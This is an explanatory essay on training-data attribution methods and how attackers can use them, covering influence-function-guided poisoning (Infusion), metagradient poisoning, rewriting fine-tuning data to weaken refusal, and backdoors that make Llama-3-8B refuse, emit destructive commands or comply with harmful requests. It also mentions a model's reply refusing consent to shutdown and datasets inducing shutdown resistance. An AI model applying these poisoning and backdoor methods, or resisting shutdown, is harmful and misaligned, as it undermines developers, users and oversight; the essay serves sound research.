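# The dual-use problem of training-data attribution tools

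## What training-data attribution computes and who uses it

Training-data attribution methods estimate how particular training examples, such as labelled images, sentences or documents, shaped the behaviour of a machine-learning model. A behaviour is anything about the trained model that can be expressed as a number, such as the probability it gives to a certain answer. An attribution method gives each example an influence score, which estimates its effect on the chosen behaviour. The user then reads the examples with the highest and lowest scores.

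People use these lists to find mislabelled data, trace a harmful output to its source, choose what to train on next and argue over who deserves payment. But because the lists show which examples push a model towards a behaviour, they also help anyone who wants to cause that behaviour. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, want developers to rely more on attribution, though they call the maps it yields dual-use and write that these "can guide targeted poisoning or concentrate harmful skills". Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions from statistics into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They used the technique both to find errors in datasets and to design altered training images that flipped a network's predictions while looking unchanged to the human eye.

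### What would change without this example

Koh and Liang framed training-data attribution as the question of how a model's predictions would change if one training point were missing. Leave-one-out retraining answers this directly by deleting the example, training again from the start, and comparing the two models. Repeating this for a million examples would take a million training runs, so most attribution methods estimate the answer from the single model already trained.

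The estimate uses the loss, its gradient and its curvature. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example, and training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to make the average loss small. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and how steeply it rises. Each training example pushes the parameters against its own gradient, and these pushes cancel out when training has reached a minimum. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes. For a model with many parameters, it is a table of second derivatives called the Hessian, written H. Removing one example moves the parameters less where curvature is high than where it is low, because the remaining data holds them in place more strongly.

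The influence function combines the three:

**score(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)**

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The training example is z, its loss is L(z, θ), and ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of that loss at the trained parameters. H is the Hessian of the average training loss, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ) is the rate at which the parameters would move if z counted for slightly more in training. The behaviour is f, its gradient is ∇f(θ), and the superscript T means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The resulting score is the change in the behaviour per unit of extra weight on z. In a training set of n examples, each has weight 1/n, so removing z changes its weight by −1/n, and the predicted effect on the behaviour is −score/n.

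The sign of an attribution score differs between papers. Koh and Liang take the loss on a test example as the behaviour, so a negative score marks a helpful training example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) drop the minus sign in *Under the Influence*, so a positive score marks an example whose removal would raise the loss. A reader who confuses the two conventions will mistake the most helpful examples for the most harmful.

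### A worked example

Suppose we fit the model y = θx by least squares to three points, (1,1), (1,2) and (2,3). With the loss ½(y − θx)² for each point, the best θ is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 9/6 = 1.5.

To estimate the effect of removing (1,2), we first compute the gradient of its loss. The model predicts 1.5 at that point, so the gradient is −(2 − 1.5) × 1 = −0.5. The second derivative of each point's loss is x², which averages (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2 over the three points. Extra weight on (1,2) therefore moves θ at the rate −(1/2) × (−0.5) = 0.25, and removing the point should change θ by −0.25/3, or about −0.083. Refitting to the other two points gives θ = 7/5 = 1.4, a change of −0.1.

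The two results differ because deleting the point removes both its pull on θ and its share of the curvature, which resists changes in θ. Summed over the data, the curvature is 6 with the point and 5 without it, so deletion shifts θ by −0.5/5 = −0.1. The influence function gives −0.5/6 = −0.083 because it describes an infinitesimally small change in the point's weight, for which the old curvature still applies. In a corpus of millions of documents, one example usually contributes only a small fraction of the total curvature, so this error shrinks, but other errors arise, as the section on accuracy below explains.

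To score a behaviour instead of a parameter, let f be the prediction at x = 2, which is 2θ and has gradient 2. The score of (1,2) is 0.5, which gives an estimate that removing the point will lower the prediction by 0.167. The actual decrease is 0.2.

The same three points show a bigger problem, because nearly everyone who acts on influence scores, with good intentions or bad, acts on sets of examples, and the effect of removing a set can differ from the sum of the separate effects. The point (2,3) lies exactly on the fitted line, so its gradient and score are zero, and refitting without it leaves θ at 1.5. But removing it together with (1,2) leaves only (1,1), which gives θ = 1. The change is −0.5, five times the sum of the two separate effects. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) states that the methods in its attribution library rely on the assumption that removing a set of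 examples has roughly the effect of removing each one, added up.

### The families of methods

Researchers judge other attribution methods against the results of retraining. Leave-one-out retrains the model without one example and measures how its behaviour changes. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages how much an example changes the behaviour when added to each possible subset of the other data. Computing it exactly for n examples takes 2ⁿ training runs, which is over a million for twenty examples. Less demanding variants train on a few hundred random subsets or approximate the value within one run. The exact versions all require the whole corpus, the training recipe and a great deal of computing power. Even exact leave-one-out can miss a document's influence. If fifty documents state the same fact, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so all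 fifty score near zero although together they taught the model the fact. Random variation between training runs can also hide the effect of a single document.

**Influence functions with EK-FAC.** The formula above requires only the final weights and a pass over the corpus to collect gradients, but the Hessian, H, is too large to compute directly. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates that block by combining two matrices of a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the scale in each direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the largest earlier application had 300 million.

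The researchers' best-known case is an assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top-ranked passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. In the largest model, the top passage was from a novel in which a spaceship's computer asks its crew to stay. This result is suggestive, but it depends on interpreting a ranking, and the researchers could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. They also note that the formula assumes training has settled at a minimum, which language models rarely reach. In practice, the estimates describe changes close to the trained parameters, so they miss abrupt reorganisations during training.

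**Trajectory methods** compute how an example changed the parameters when the model trained on it, then follow that change through every later update to the end of training. MAGIC does this almost exactly by differentiating through the whole training run, while SOURCE splits the run into a few segments and treats each as uniform. Both require intermediate checkpoints, which are states of the model saved during training. Developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final checkpoint, so outsiders can apply these methods to their own fine-tuning but not to the original pretraining.

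The gradient methods that need the least compute ignore curvature or estimate it roughly, and score a training example by how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient of the behaviour. To save space, they first multiply each gradient, which may have billions of entries, by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. *TRAK* (2023) and TrackStar both use these compressed gradients. Both methods require the model's weights and the training corpus, and the compressed gradients can be reused for later questions. TRAK also relies on treating the network as approximately linear in its parameters. A high score means that two gradients are similar, which can result from shared format or common words as well as shared content.

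Text-matching methods rank documents by their similarity to a model's output. BM25, an old search-engine formula, scores documents by the words they share with the output and gives rare words more weight. Embedding retrieval compares vectors computed by a separate language model. Both methods need only the output and the corpus, not access to the model under study. They therefore can't show that a document caused the output, because its score is the same whether or not the model trained on it.

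Text matching is still hard to beat on facts. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) gave a small model one further update on the top-ranked training passage and measured how far the probability of a generated sentence moved. On Wikipedia text, the passage chosen by BM25, a text-matching method, moved it by 159%, compared with 3.9% for TrackStar and 134% for the paper's own method. That method briefly trains one copy of the model towards the output and another away from it, then looks for training passages whose loss differs between the copies. On literary style, using the top twenty passages, it moved the probability by 471%, compared with 104% for BM25, as one would expect when the influence lies in style rather than shared words.

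Influence functions, trajectory methods and gradient comparison all require access to the model's weights and gradients (white-box access). Most people can see only the model's outputs (black-box access). They can compute scores on a proxy model that they can inspect and hope that the scores carry over to the original model.

### How accurate the scores are

The obvious way to check a prediction is to remove the examples in question, retrain the model, and compare the actual result with the predicted one. Researchers usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

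*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the error in trajectory methods came from formulas that assumed simple gradient descent. Nearly everyone trains language models with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps a running average of past gradients and rescales each step. A corrected formula, AdamW-influence, raised the correlation for GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.73 at one setting. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation depended heavily on the learning rate (the size of the training steps). It was 0.67 at a very low rate and 0.28 at a rate twelve times higher.

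In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several attribution methods. They trained three language models on 512 short passages for 16 updates, repeated the training 50 times with a different passage left out each time, and measured the loss on 64 held-out passages.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 | too large | too large |
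| AdamW-influence, sampled gradients | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | too large | too large |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | too large |
| EK-FAC | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

"Too large" means the run needed more than one high-end GPU or more than a terabyte of disk. The sampled version of AdamW-influence uses only a random selection of gradient entries and loses surprisingly little.

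These figures come from very short training runs. Quirke and colleagues used a different test, predicting the behavior of 400 retrained copies of a fine-tuned GPT-2, and got 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. The methods rank in the same order as for GPT-2 in the table, but EK-FAC drops from 0.66 to 0.26, so a method's accuracy figure means very little unless it is quoted with the test that produced it.

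Retraining is expensive, so researchers also judge attribution scores by how useful they are in tasks such as tracing a fact to its source, as *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes. Sindlinger and colleagues made this kind of test stricter by training models with and without all the sentences that showed a given grammatical construction or stated a given fact. They kept the cases that only the full model had learned and counted how many of the ten top-scored sentences came from the withheld set. The share reached 86% for one construction ("there are few cars") and 30% for reflexives such as "himself" in the largest model, and it never exceeded 35% for facts. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, such as Paris without France. Some of these sentences may have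 influenced the model, since a model can learn to guess well from how often a name occurs, but they would still be poor evidence that a particular document taught it the fact.

Attribution becomes less accurate when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so that the documents stating a fact were its only possible source. When the number of documents per fact rose from one to fifty, the share of sources that TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to under 10%, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that copied the wording of the question but contained no answer reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero.

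They traced part of the fault to the choice of loss. The usual training loss has a gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct word. At p = 0.99 the factor is 0.01, so the words the model has learned best contribute almost nothing to the score. Using a loss without this factor, and scoring each document only by its strongest words, raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. The loss change also helped on real facts. When they removed the documents TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy fell by 40%, compared with 8% before the change. Attribution has therefore been improving quickly through fairly simple repairs.

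The methods also disagree with each other. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared twelve of them on seven models and five tasks. Rankings from methods in the same family agreed moderately at best, and rankings from different families hardly agreed at all. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, and gradient methods' scores predicted one another's orderings well. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because the test fits a new weight for each query, so a method that ordered every pair backwards would also pass. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim.

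### Who uses attribution, and for what

Users don't have to write the software themselves. Bergson, from the research group EleutherAI, is free to install and includes MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar. The library dattri-LLM collects gradients from an existing training run without changes to its code, and Liu and colleagues ran it on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four GPUs. The main obstacle for most would-be users is access to the weights and the training data.

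Developers have both, and they want better models. Liu and colleagues scored each batch of fine-tuning data against the target task and discarded the lower-scoring half. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts test text, fell from 6.31 to 5.11. Matlin and colleagues caution that a score describes what an example contributed in the past, and that the data that was most influential then may not be the best data to use next.

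Safety researchers want to know which training data gave a model a dangerous ability or led to an alarming answer. Quirke and colleagues scored individual words in a model's fine-tuning data by their contribution to its performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scored tenth raised the loss on that test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random tenth. These scores could help a developer filter out hazardous text, but someone who wants the dangerous ability could use them to choose which text to keep.

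Auditors want findings that hold up when the company disputes them, and those outside the company usually depend on it for access. Copyright claimants want to show that a model used their work and that the work mattered to the output, but the developer holds the corpus that would settle the claim. Data suppliers want a number on which to base payment, so they are drawn to the Shapley value for its guarantees of fair division. All of them need the score for one document, or for one owner's documents, to be right. This is difficult for current methods. On the two larger models in the table, the rank correlations lie between 0.275 and 0.639, and both TRAK and EK-FAC recover fewer of the true sources when many documents repeat the same fact.

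An attacker has an easier job, because not every score has to be right. In data poisoning, the attacker places or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger, so ordinary testing can miss it. For poisoning, it may be enough that the highest-scoring examples work better than random ones, and anyone with a proxy model can test them first. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes a poisoning attack called Infusion, which uses influence functions to select and alter existing training examples. Other attackers use the scores to look for signs of what the training data contains.

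The usual measure of a poisoning attack is its success rate, the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. The relevant measure of how much an attribution tool adds to the danger is marginal uplift, which is how much better the attacker does with the tool than with the best alternative at the same cost. Suppose an attack guided by influence scores succeeds on 65% of inputs, and an attacker who spends the same money but picks examples by text matching succeeds on 60%. Attribution then adds five percentage points to an attack that would be serious without it.

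## Infusion: using influence functions to alter training data

An attacker who uses influence scores only to pick examples is limited to existing examples. But the formula behind the scores can also predict the effect of slightly editing an example and leaving it in the training set. The attacker can therefore reverse the usual order of attribution, starting with the behaviour they want and calculating which edits should produce it.

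### From removing an example to editing it

Koh and Liang worked out the effect of an edit in their 2017 paper by treating it as a swap. Let z be the original example and z + δ the edited one, where δ is the list of changes to its numbers. The swap takes weight 1/n away from z and gives it to z + δ. Since extra weight on an example moves the parameters at the rate −H⁻¹∇L, the two changes together give

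**Δθ ≈ −(1/n) · H⁻¹ · [∇L(z + δ, θ) − ∇L(z, θ)]**

The parameters move only if the edit changes the example's gradient. This version of the formula covers any kind of edit, including a new label or a different word. If the example consists of continuous numbers, such as the brightness of pixels, and the edit is small, then the difference in brackets is close to a derivative multiplied by δ:

**Δθ ≈ −(1/n) · H⁻¹ · [∇z∇θL(z, θ)] · δ**

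The term in brackets is called the mixed derivative. It is a table with one row for each parameter and one column for each pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which one parameter's gradient changes as one pixel value changes. To get the effect on a behaviour f, we multiply Δθ by the gradient of f:

**Δf ≈ gᵀδ, where g = −(1/n) · [∇z∇θL(z, θ)]ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇f(θ)**

The vector g has one entry for each pixel value. The entry's sign shows whether brightening the pixel (positive) or darkening it (negative) should strengthen the behaviour. The product H⁻¹∇f is the same for every training example, so the attacker needs to compute it only once for each behaviour. Because g is the gradient of a single number with respect to the pixels, the attacker also never has to store the mixed derivative, which would have about three billion entries for a small colour image of 3,072 values and a model with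 a million parameters.

In the least-squares example, the points were (1,1), (1,2) and (2,3), the best θ was 1.5, and the prediction at x = 2 was 3.0. Suppose someone wants to raise that prediction to 3.5 by changing one label. The gradient of a point's loss is −x(y − θx), so raising y by δ changes the gradient by −xδ. With n = 3 and an average curvature of 2, θ moves by xδ/6 and the prediction at x = 2 moves by xδ/3. Increasing the prediction by 0.5 therefore requires raising the label of (1,2) by 1.5 or the label of (2,3) by 0.75. Refitting with either edit gives θ = 10.5/6 = 1.75 and a prediction of 3.5. The estimate is exact here because the loss is quadratic and changing a label doesn't change the curvature.

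The calculation also shows which example needs the least editing, and this may not be the one with the largest influence score. The point (2,3) lies on the fitted line and has a score of zero, yet it needs half as much editing as (1,2). The score depends on the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters, while the effect of an edit depends on how much that gradient changes when the example is edited.

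Editing an image while keeping its label is like changing x while keeping y fixed, which makes the estimate only approximate. For the point (2,3), the mixed derivative with respect to x is 2θx − y = 3. The formula predicts that moving the point from x = 2 to x = 1.5 will raise θ by 0.25. Refitting raises it by 0.265, because the edit also changes the curvature.

Koh and Liang tested the idea on an image classifier that told dogs from fish. They trained only the network's last layer, using 1,800 images, and the classifier got 591 of 600 test images right. For each of these 591, they looked for changes to a single training image, too small to see, that would make the retrained classifier get the test image wrong. They succeeded for 57% of the test images by editing one training image, 77% by editing two, and all but one by editing ten. The setting was favourable because training only the last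 layer is equivalent to logistic regression, which has a single minimum, so the formula's assumptions nearly hold. Koh and Liang also expected the attack to get harder as the training set grew. They proposed using the size of g to measure how vulnerable a model is to such attacks, which would make it useful to the model's developer too.

### The Infusion experiments

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to networks in which every layer is trained. It replaced the exact Hessian with the EK-FAC approximation and used damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature to keep the inverse stable. Damping is a standard fix for networks that have not reached a minimum, though Sindlinger and colleagues point to evidence that such fixes shift the estimate away from the effect of removing an example.

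The attacker in Rosser and colleagues' threat model can alter 100 to 200 documents in a large corpus. The attacker has white-box access to a proxy model and a representative sample of the training data, but cannot control the order of training or any later fine-tuning. The attacker also avoids inserting explicit demonstrations of the target behaviour, so a filter for harmful or mislabelled content might miss the edits, although the researchers did not test one.

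The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships and automobiles. Rosser and colleagues trained a small network on 45,000 of the images for ten epochs (passes through the data). They then chose a test image and a target class, for example an automobile that they wanted the network to classify as a ship. They used EK-FAC scores to pick the 100 training images (0.2% of the training set) that most reduced the network's tendency to predict the target class. They altered the pixels of those images in the direction given by g, returned to the network's state after nine epochs, and ran the tenth epoch on the altered data.

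Infusion reports 2,000 trials, covering 200 test images and ten target classes. The probability of the target class rose in every trial, by 23 percentage points on average. Since every change was positive, the standard deviation of 28 points means that many of the gains were small and some were very large.

The share of trials in which the target was the network's top prediction rose from 10% to 37%. It started at 10% because Rosser and colleagues used all ten classes as targets for each image, including the one the network already predicted. That leaves 1,800 trials in which the attack could change the top prediction, and it did so in 547, a success rate of about 30%.

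Rosser and colleagues compared Infusion with simpler attacks in 50 trials for each method. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits matters. Infusion also did much better than replacing the single most influential training image with a mislabelled copy of the test image. But replacing all 100 images with mislabelled copies generally worked better than Infusion, which matched it only in some trials. An attacker who doesn't mind leaving obvious evidence would do better with the cruder method. Infusion's advantage is that its edits are hard to see and leave the labels correct.

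Editing the 100 images with the most negative scores gave a much stronger attack than editing random images, the images with the highest scores, or the last 100 in training order. Rosser and colleagues didn't try ranking images by how much an edit to each would achieve, the ranking that put (2,3) first in the least-squares example.

Infusion also tested whether edits computed on one kind of network would affect another, using a residual network and a simpler convolutional network, with three test images for each of the 100 combinations of true and target class. Transfer was weak and inconsistent, though it was stronger from the simpler network to the residual one than the other way round. In some combinations the target probability rose by 20 to 50 percentage points, but those figures are for the best of the three images. An attacker who uses the wrong proxy for a model they cannot inspect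 can therefore sometimes succeed, but not reliably.

### Where the attack weakens

The CIFAR-10 network was trained on clean images for nine epochs and on the altered ones only in the tenth. An attacker who plants altered images in a public dataset can't arrange this, because the developer trains on them from the start. When Rosser and colleagues repeated the attack with longer retraining, up to all ten epochs from scratch, its effect generally shrank. The formula describes small changes around one trained model, and longer retraining gives the parameters more time to move away from that model's values.

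Language models posed further problems. Rosser and colleagues first tried a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, that had learned to encrypt text with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. They tried to make the model use a different shift from the one in its instructions. In the example they examine most closely, the edits made the wrong shift more likely, but the model gave the right one such a high probability that its answer stayed the same. Across 1,517 trials, the attack worked better on shifts to which the model already gave a relatively high probability. In this experiment they altered the model's internal representation of the training text, which a real attacker can't do by editing documents, so these modest results overstate the danger.

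Next they trained a model with 8 million parameters on about two million short children's stories and tried to make it predict one animal's name in place of another. They altered 100 stories, changing about a tenth of each, and repeated the last 1,000 training steps. On average, the probability of the chosen animal rose more than that of the eight other animals they tracked. But the model's prediction flipped at only about 0.1% of the relevant positions. The attack was also no longer hidden, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly. The altered story that Rosser and colleagues print is visibly garbled.

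Rosser and colleagues give several likely reasons for the weaker result: less accurate influence estimates, a smaller share of altered data, and the difficulty of editing words. The experiment doesn't separate their effects. They conclude that there is no good evidence that current attacks would survive full pretraining or post-training, but add that a defender has to guard against every combination that works, because an attacker needs only one. They suggest that attackers could include later fine-tuning in the calculation and look for edits that survive it, though they have not tried this. They believe that publishing the method serves AI safety.

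### Differentiating through training

The influence-function approximation might be causing the fading. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) avoids that approximation by using metagradients. A metagradient is the gradient of a trained model's behaviour with respect to something decided before training, such as the value of a pixel in a training image. It is computed by working backwards through every update of the training run.

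Computing the metagradient requires the model's state at each training step, and storing every state would take too much space. The REPLAY algorithm saves a few states and reruns parts of the training to recover the others, so its memory use grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. If the training loss has a single minimum and training reaches it, the metagradient reduces to an inverse-Hessian formula like the one Infusion uses, but for deep networks the two can differ.

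Among other uses, Engstrom and colleagues tested poisoning. Their attacker knows the training set and the training procedure, can replace 2.5% of the data, and wants the model to do badly on images in general. They took 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and repeatedly changed them in the direction that would raise the trained model's loss. This reduced the model's accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the strongest earlier attack reduced it by less than one percentage point under the same limits. Attackers had previously struggled to lower accuracy by more than the percentage of data they corrupted, so a loss of 14 points from 2.5% of the data is a large advance.

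At each stage of the attack, Engstrom and colleagues trained a new model from a random start with the data in a new order. Unlike with Infusion, the damage therefore did not depend on introducing the poison late in training.

The attack depends on a smooth training procedure, meaning one in which small changes to the data change the metagradient only slightly. Ordinary procedures often aren't smooth, and give useless or infinite metagradients. Engstrom and colleagues had to alter the network, for instance by moving its normalisation layers and scaling down its output. A real attacker can't make the victim use the altered network, so they also trained a standard network on the poisoned data. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so most of the damage carried over.

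### Does more accurate attribution make attacks stronger?

The calculation that made attribution nearly exact had already produced a much stronger poisoning attack. A month after the poisoning result, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) used the same backward calculation for attribution, this time taking the gradient with respect to the weight of each training example. In tests that retrained models without random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.96 for MAGIC and about 0.25 for older methods. In tests that fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, it was 0.97 for MAGIC, and the older methods did no better than guessing. A single gradient of this kind, called a metagradient, gives predictions for every possible subset of the training data (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026).

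The difference between Infusion and the metagradient attack is still poor evidence for the link, because the two attacks differ in too many other ways. Engstrom and colleagues corrupted a share of the data over ten times as large as Infusion's, and they could change labels as well as pixels. Their images didn't have to look natural, as long as the pixel values were valid. They also recomputed the gradient after each round of retraining and targeted overall accuracy, whereas Infusion targets one prediction.

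*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) is a closer comparison. In it, Thrush, Park and colleagues trained one language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that a second model, trained on the paraphrases, would have some chosen property. The first model's reward for each paraphrase was the paraphrase's influence score for that property. The researchers chose odd properties to test how finely they could control the second model. In one experiment, the changes to a block of GPT-2's weights had to form the number 67 when displayed as a 42-pixel image.

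The method worked with metagradients computed through Adam, a common optimizer closely related to AdamW. The only perfect copy of the 67 came from differentiating through all 96 training steps. When Thrush and colleagues used plain gradient descent in the calculation, the paraphrases failed to produce the property. For a single training step, the gradient-descent version reduces to plain gradient comparison.

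This is the best evidence that accuracy matters, but it has limits. The failed version ignores curvature, so it is cruder than EK-FAC and doesn't show what Infusion would gain from better scores. Performance was also only weakly related to the number of training steps in the calculation. Still, the success shows that the problem of editing text word by word can be avoided, because a language model can use the scores to write whole new passages.

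Exact scores also require detailed knowledge of how the model was trained. MAGIC predicts how a particular model would have turned out with different data, given the same starting parameters and the same order of examples. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the validity of its scores also depends on the training recipe. An outsider trying to poison someone else's pretraining run does not have all this information.

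For small models and fine-tuning, MAGIC suits someone with a single target better than someone with many questions. Each question takes about three to five times as much computing as training the model once. An auditor with a thousand questions would have to run the calculation a thousand times, while an attacker may care about only one behaviour and would have to repeat the calculation only as the edits develop. At the scale of pretraining, even one calculation is beyond most outsiders.

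Rough scores can be useful to an attacker too. There appears to be no independent replication of Infusion, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tests a related idea on a larger scale, using four language models with one to seven billion parameters. It uses EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their effect on a behaviour, mainly declining to answer unanswerable questions. Removing the selected 2.5% of examples, or counting them twice, had weak and erratic effects, so the scores were poor predictors of the effect of reweighting, which they are meant to estimate. But rewriting the answers in those examples to encourage or discourage the behaviour, while keeping the questions, changed the model's behaviour more than doing the same to random examples.

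They repeated the experiment with refusal of harmful requests on OLMo2-7B. The table gives the model's scores on five safety tests after they rewrote answers to weaken refusal in either random examples or those EK-FAC ranked as most supportive of refusal. Higher scores are safer.

| Test | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | 0.792 | 0.346 | 0.334 |
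| DAN | 0.693 | 0.520 | 0.567 |
| TrustLLM | 0.763 | 0.573 | 0.445 |
| WildGuard | 0.937 | 0.677 | 0.514 |
| HarmBench | 0.841 | 0.631 | 0.416 |

Rewriting randomly chosen examples already did a lot of damage. Choosing examples by the ranking added 13 to 22 points of damage on three of the tests, made almost no difference on WildJailbreak, and did slightly less damage than random choice on DAN. Unlike Infusion's edits, the rewritten answers openly show the behaviour, so a developer who read them could notice. The experiment also assumes an attacker who can rewrite one in forty of the fine-tuning examples.

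Disguised data can also work on language models. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) set out to collect ordinary-looking fine-tuning datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader wouldn't expect. One of their four methods adapts the attribution-guided generator of Thrush and colleagues. Together the methods produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the data identified a behaviour it caused in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86% on the same sample.

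Ye and colleagues searched for these datasets with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and many of the datasets also worked on larger models and other model families. That is much better transfer than Infusion achieved between two small image networks. But the comparison favours the newer work, since each fine-tuning run used only one dataset of about 150 examples, with no clean data to dilute it.

Attribution was not essential to this success either. Another of the four methods, an evolutionary search, also succeeded consistently across the behaviours, and it uses no influence scores. A language model proposes descriptions of datasets, and the researchers fine-tune a small model on each dataset, measure the result and keep the best descriptions for the next round. Ye and colleagues did not give the methods equal amounts of compute, so their results can't show how much compute an attacker would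 save by using attribution.

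## Poison selection: how much attribution adds to an attack

To measure how much influence scores help an attacker, an experiment must compare ways of choosing the poisoned examples while keeping the attack and the budget the same. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on language models.

### The comparison

In this threat model, the attacker adds a few poisoned examples to data that someone else will use to fine-tune a model. To make each one, the attacker takes an existing request, adds the trigger and replaces the reply. The attacker can't change the clean data, the model or the training procedure, but can run trials beforehand. Each trial fine-tunes a copy of the model on the clean data plus one candidate set of poisoned examples, then measures the attack success rate.

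Muhamed and colleagues tested three backdoors in Llama-3-8B. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger makes the model refuse harmless requests, answer with a destructive computer command, or agree to harmful requests. The attacker adds four, five or two poisoned examples, respectively, to 100 or 200 clean ones. There are about 27 billion ways to choose four examples from a pool of 900. Across the three tasks, the attack's success rate varied from 3% to 80% with the set chosen.

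An attacker can try sets of poison examples at random, or try the sets whose examples have the highest total influence scores. The third option is a learned search, which uses the results of trial runs to predict which other sets will work and then tests the most promising ones. With each method, the attacker keeps the set that does best in the trials, and the table gives that set's success rate on separate test prompts.

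| How the attacker chooses | Trial runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, untested | none | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| By attribution | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| By attribution | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| At random, keeping the best | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| By learned search | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

The attribution rows show results for the method with the best average among the main ones compared. It combines TRAK scores with a measure of how similar the model's internal representations of each candidate and of the prompts the attacker wants to affect are. With ten trial runs, TRAK alone averaged 31% and never succeeded on the compliance task, where even an untested random set works 28% of the time.

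### The marginal uplift

The scores add less than the full 16 percentage points between 24% and 40%. The 24% is the average for random sets that the attacker never tests, whereas the 40% comes from testing ten sets and keeping the best. An attacker without scores could also test ten sets.

Muhamed and colleagues make that fairer comparison in a larger version of the experiment, with more clean data, longer training, and five or nine poisoned examples. With ten trial runs each, the best of the random sets averaged 34% and the best single attribution method in the main comparison averaged 38%, so attribution added only four points. They also report 49% for a TRAK-guided search, but that figure uses the better of two versions for each task. A real attacker would have to test both versions to know which was better, and could have used those extra runs to test more random sets.

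Attribution and random choice both reach 56% with 1,500 trial runs, so attribution scores add nothing on average. The learned search is the best alternative with the same number of runs, and it beats attribution by 21 points. The paper's headline result, a 30-point advantage for the learned search, is a less fair comparison because the search gets 1,500 runs and the attribution methods get ten.

Attribution and random choice tie overall, but the results differ widely by task. Attribution beats random choice by 19 points on refusal, but loses by 8 on the command task and by 11 on compliance. Effective sets are rare on the refusal task, where 82% of random sets never succeed, so a roughly accurate ranking saves a lot of searching. On the other two tasks, a typical random set works fairly often, and searching only the highest-scored sets may exclude better ones.

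The accuracy of the scores follows the same order. Muhamed and colleagues trained the model with each candidate as the only poisoned example and compared the results with TRAK's ranking. The rank correlation was 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for the command task and −0.17 for compliance. Three tasks are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that attribution helps only where its scores are at least moderately accurate. An attacker can't know whether they are without some trial runs.

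The tie also doesn't hold for every model. On SmolLM, a much smaller model with 360 million parameters, TRAK reached 36% with ten trial runs and 54% with 1,500, while random choice levelled off at about 45%. Random choice still passed 36% in fewer than 100 runs, and the learned search reached 68% with about 370.

### Why scores for single examples fall short

Some of the shortfall comes from inaccurate attribution scores. On the compliance task, only three of TRAK's top 100 candidates were among the 100 that worked best alone, whereas 100 candidates picked at random would have included twelve or thirteen on average.

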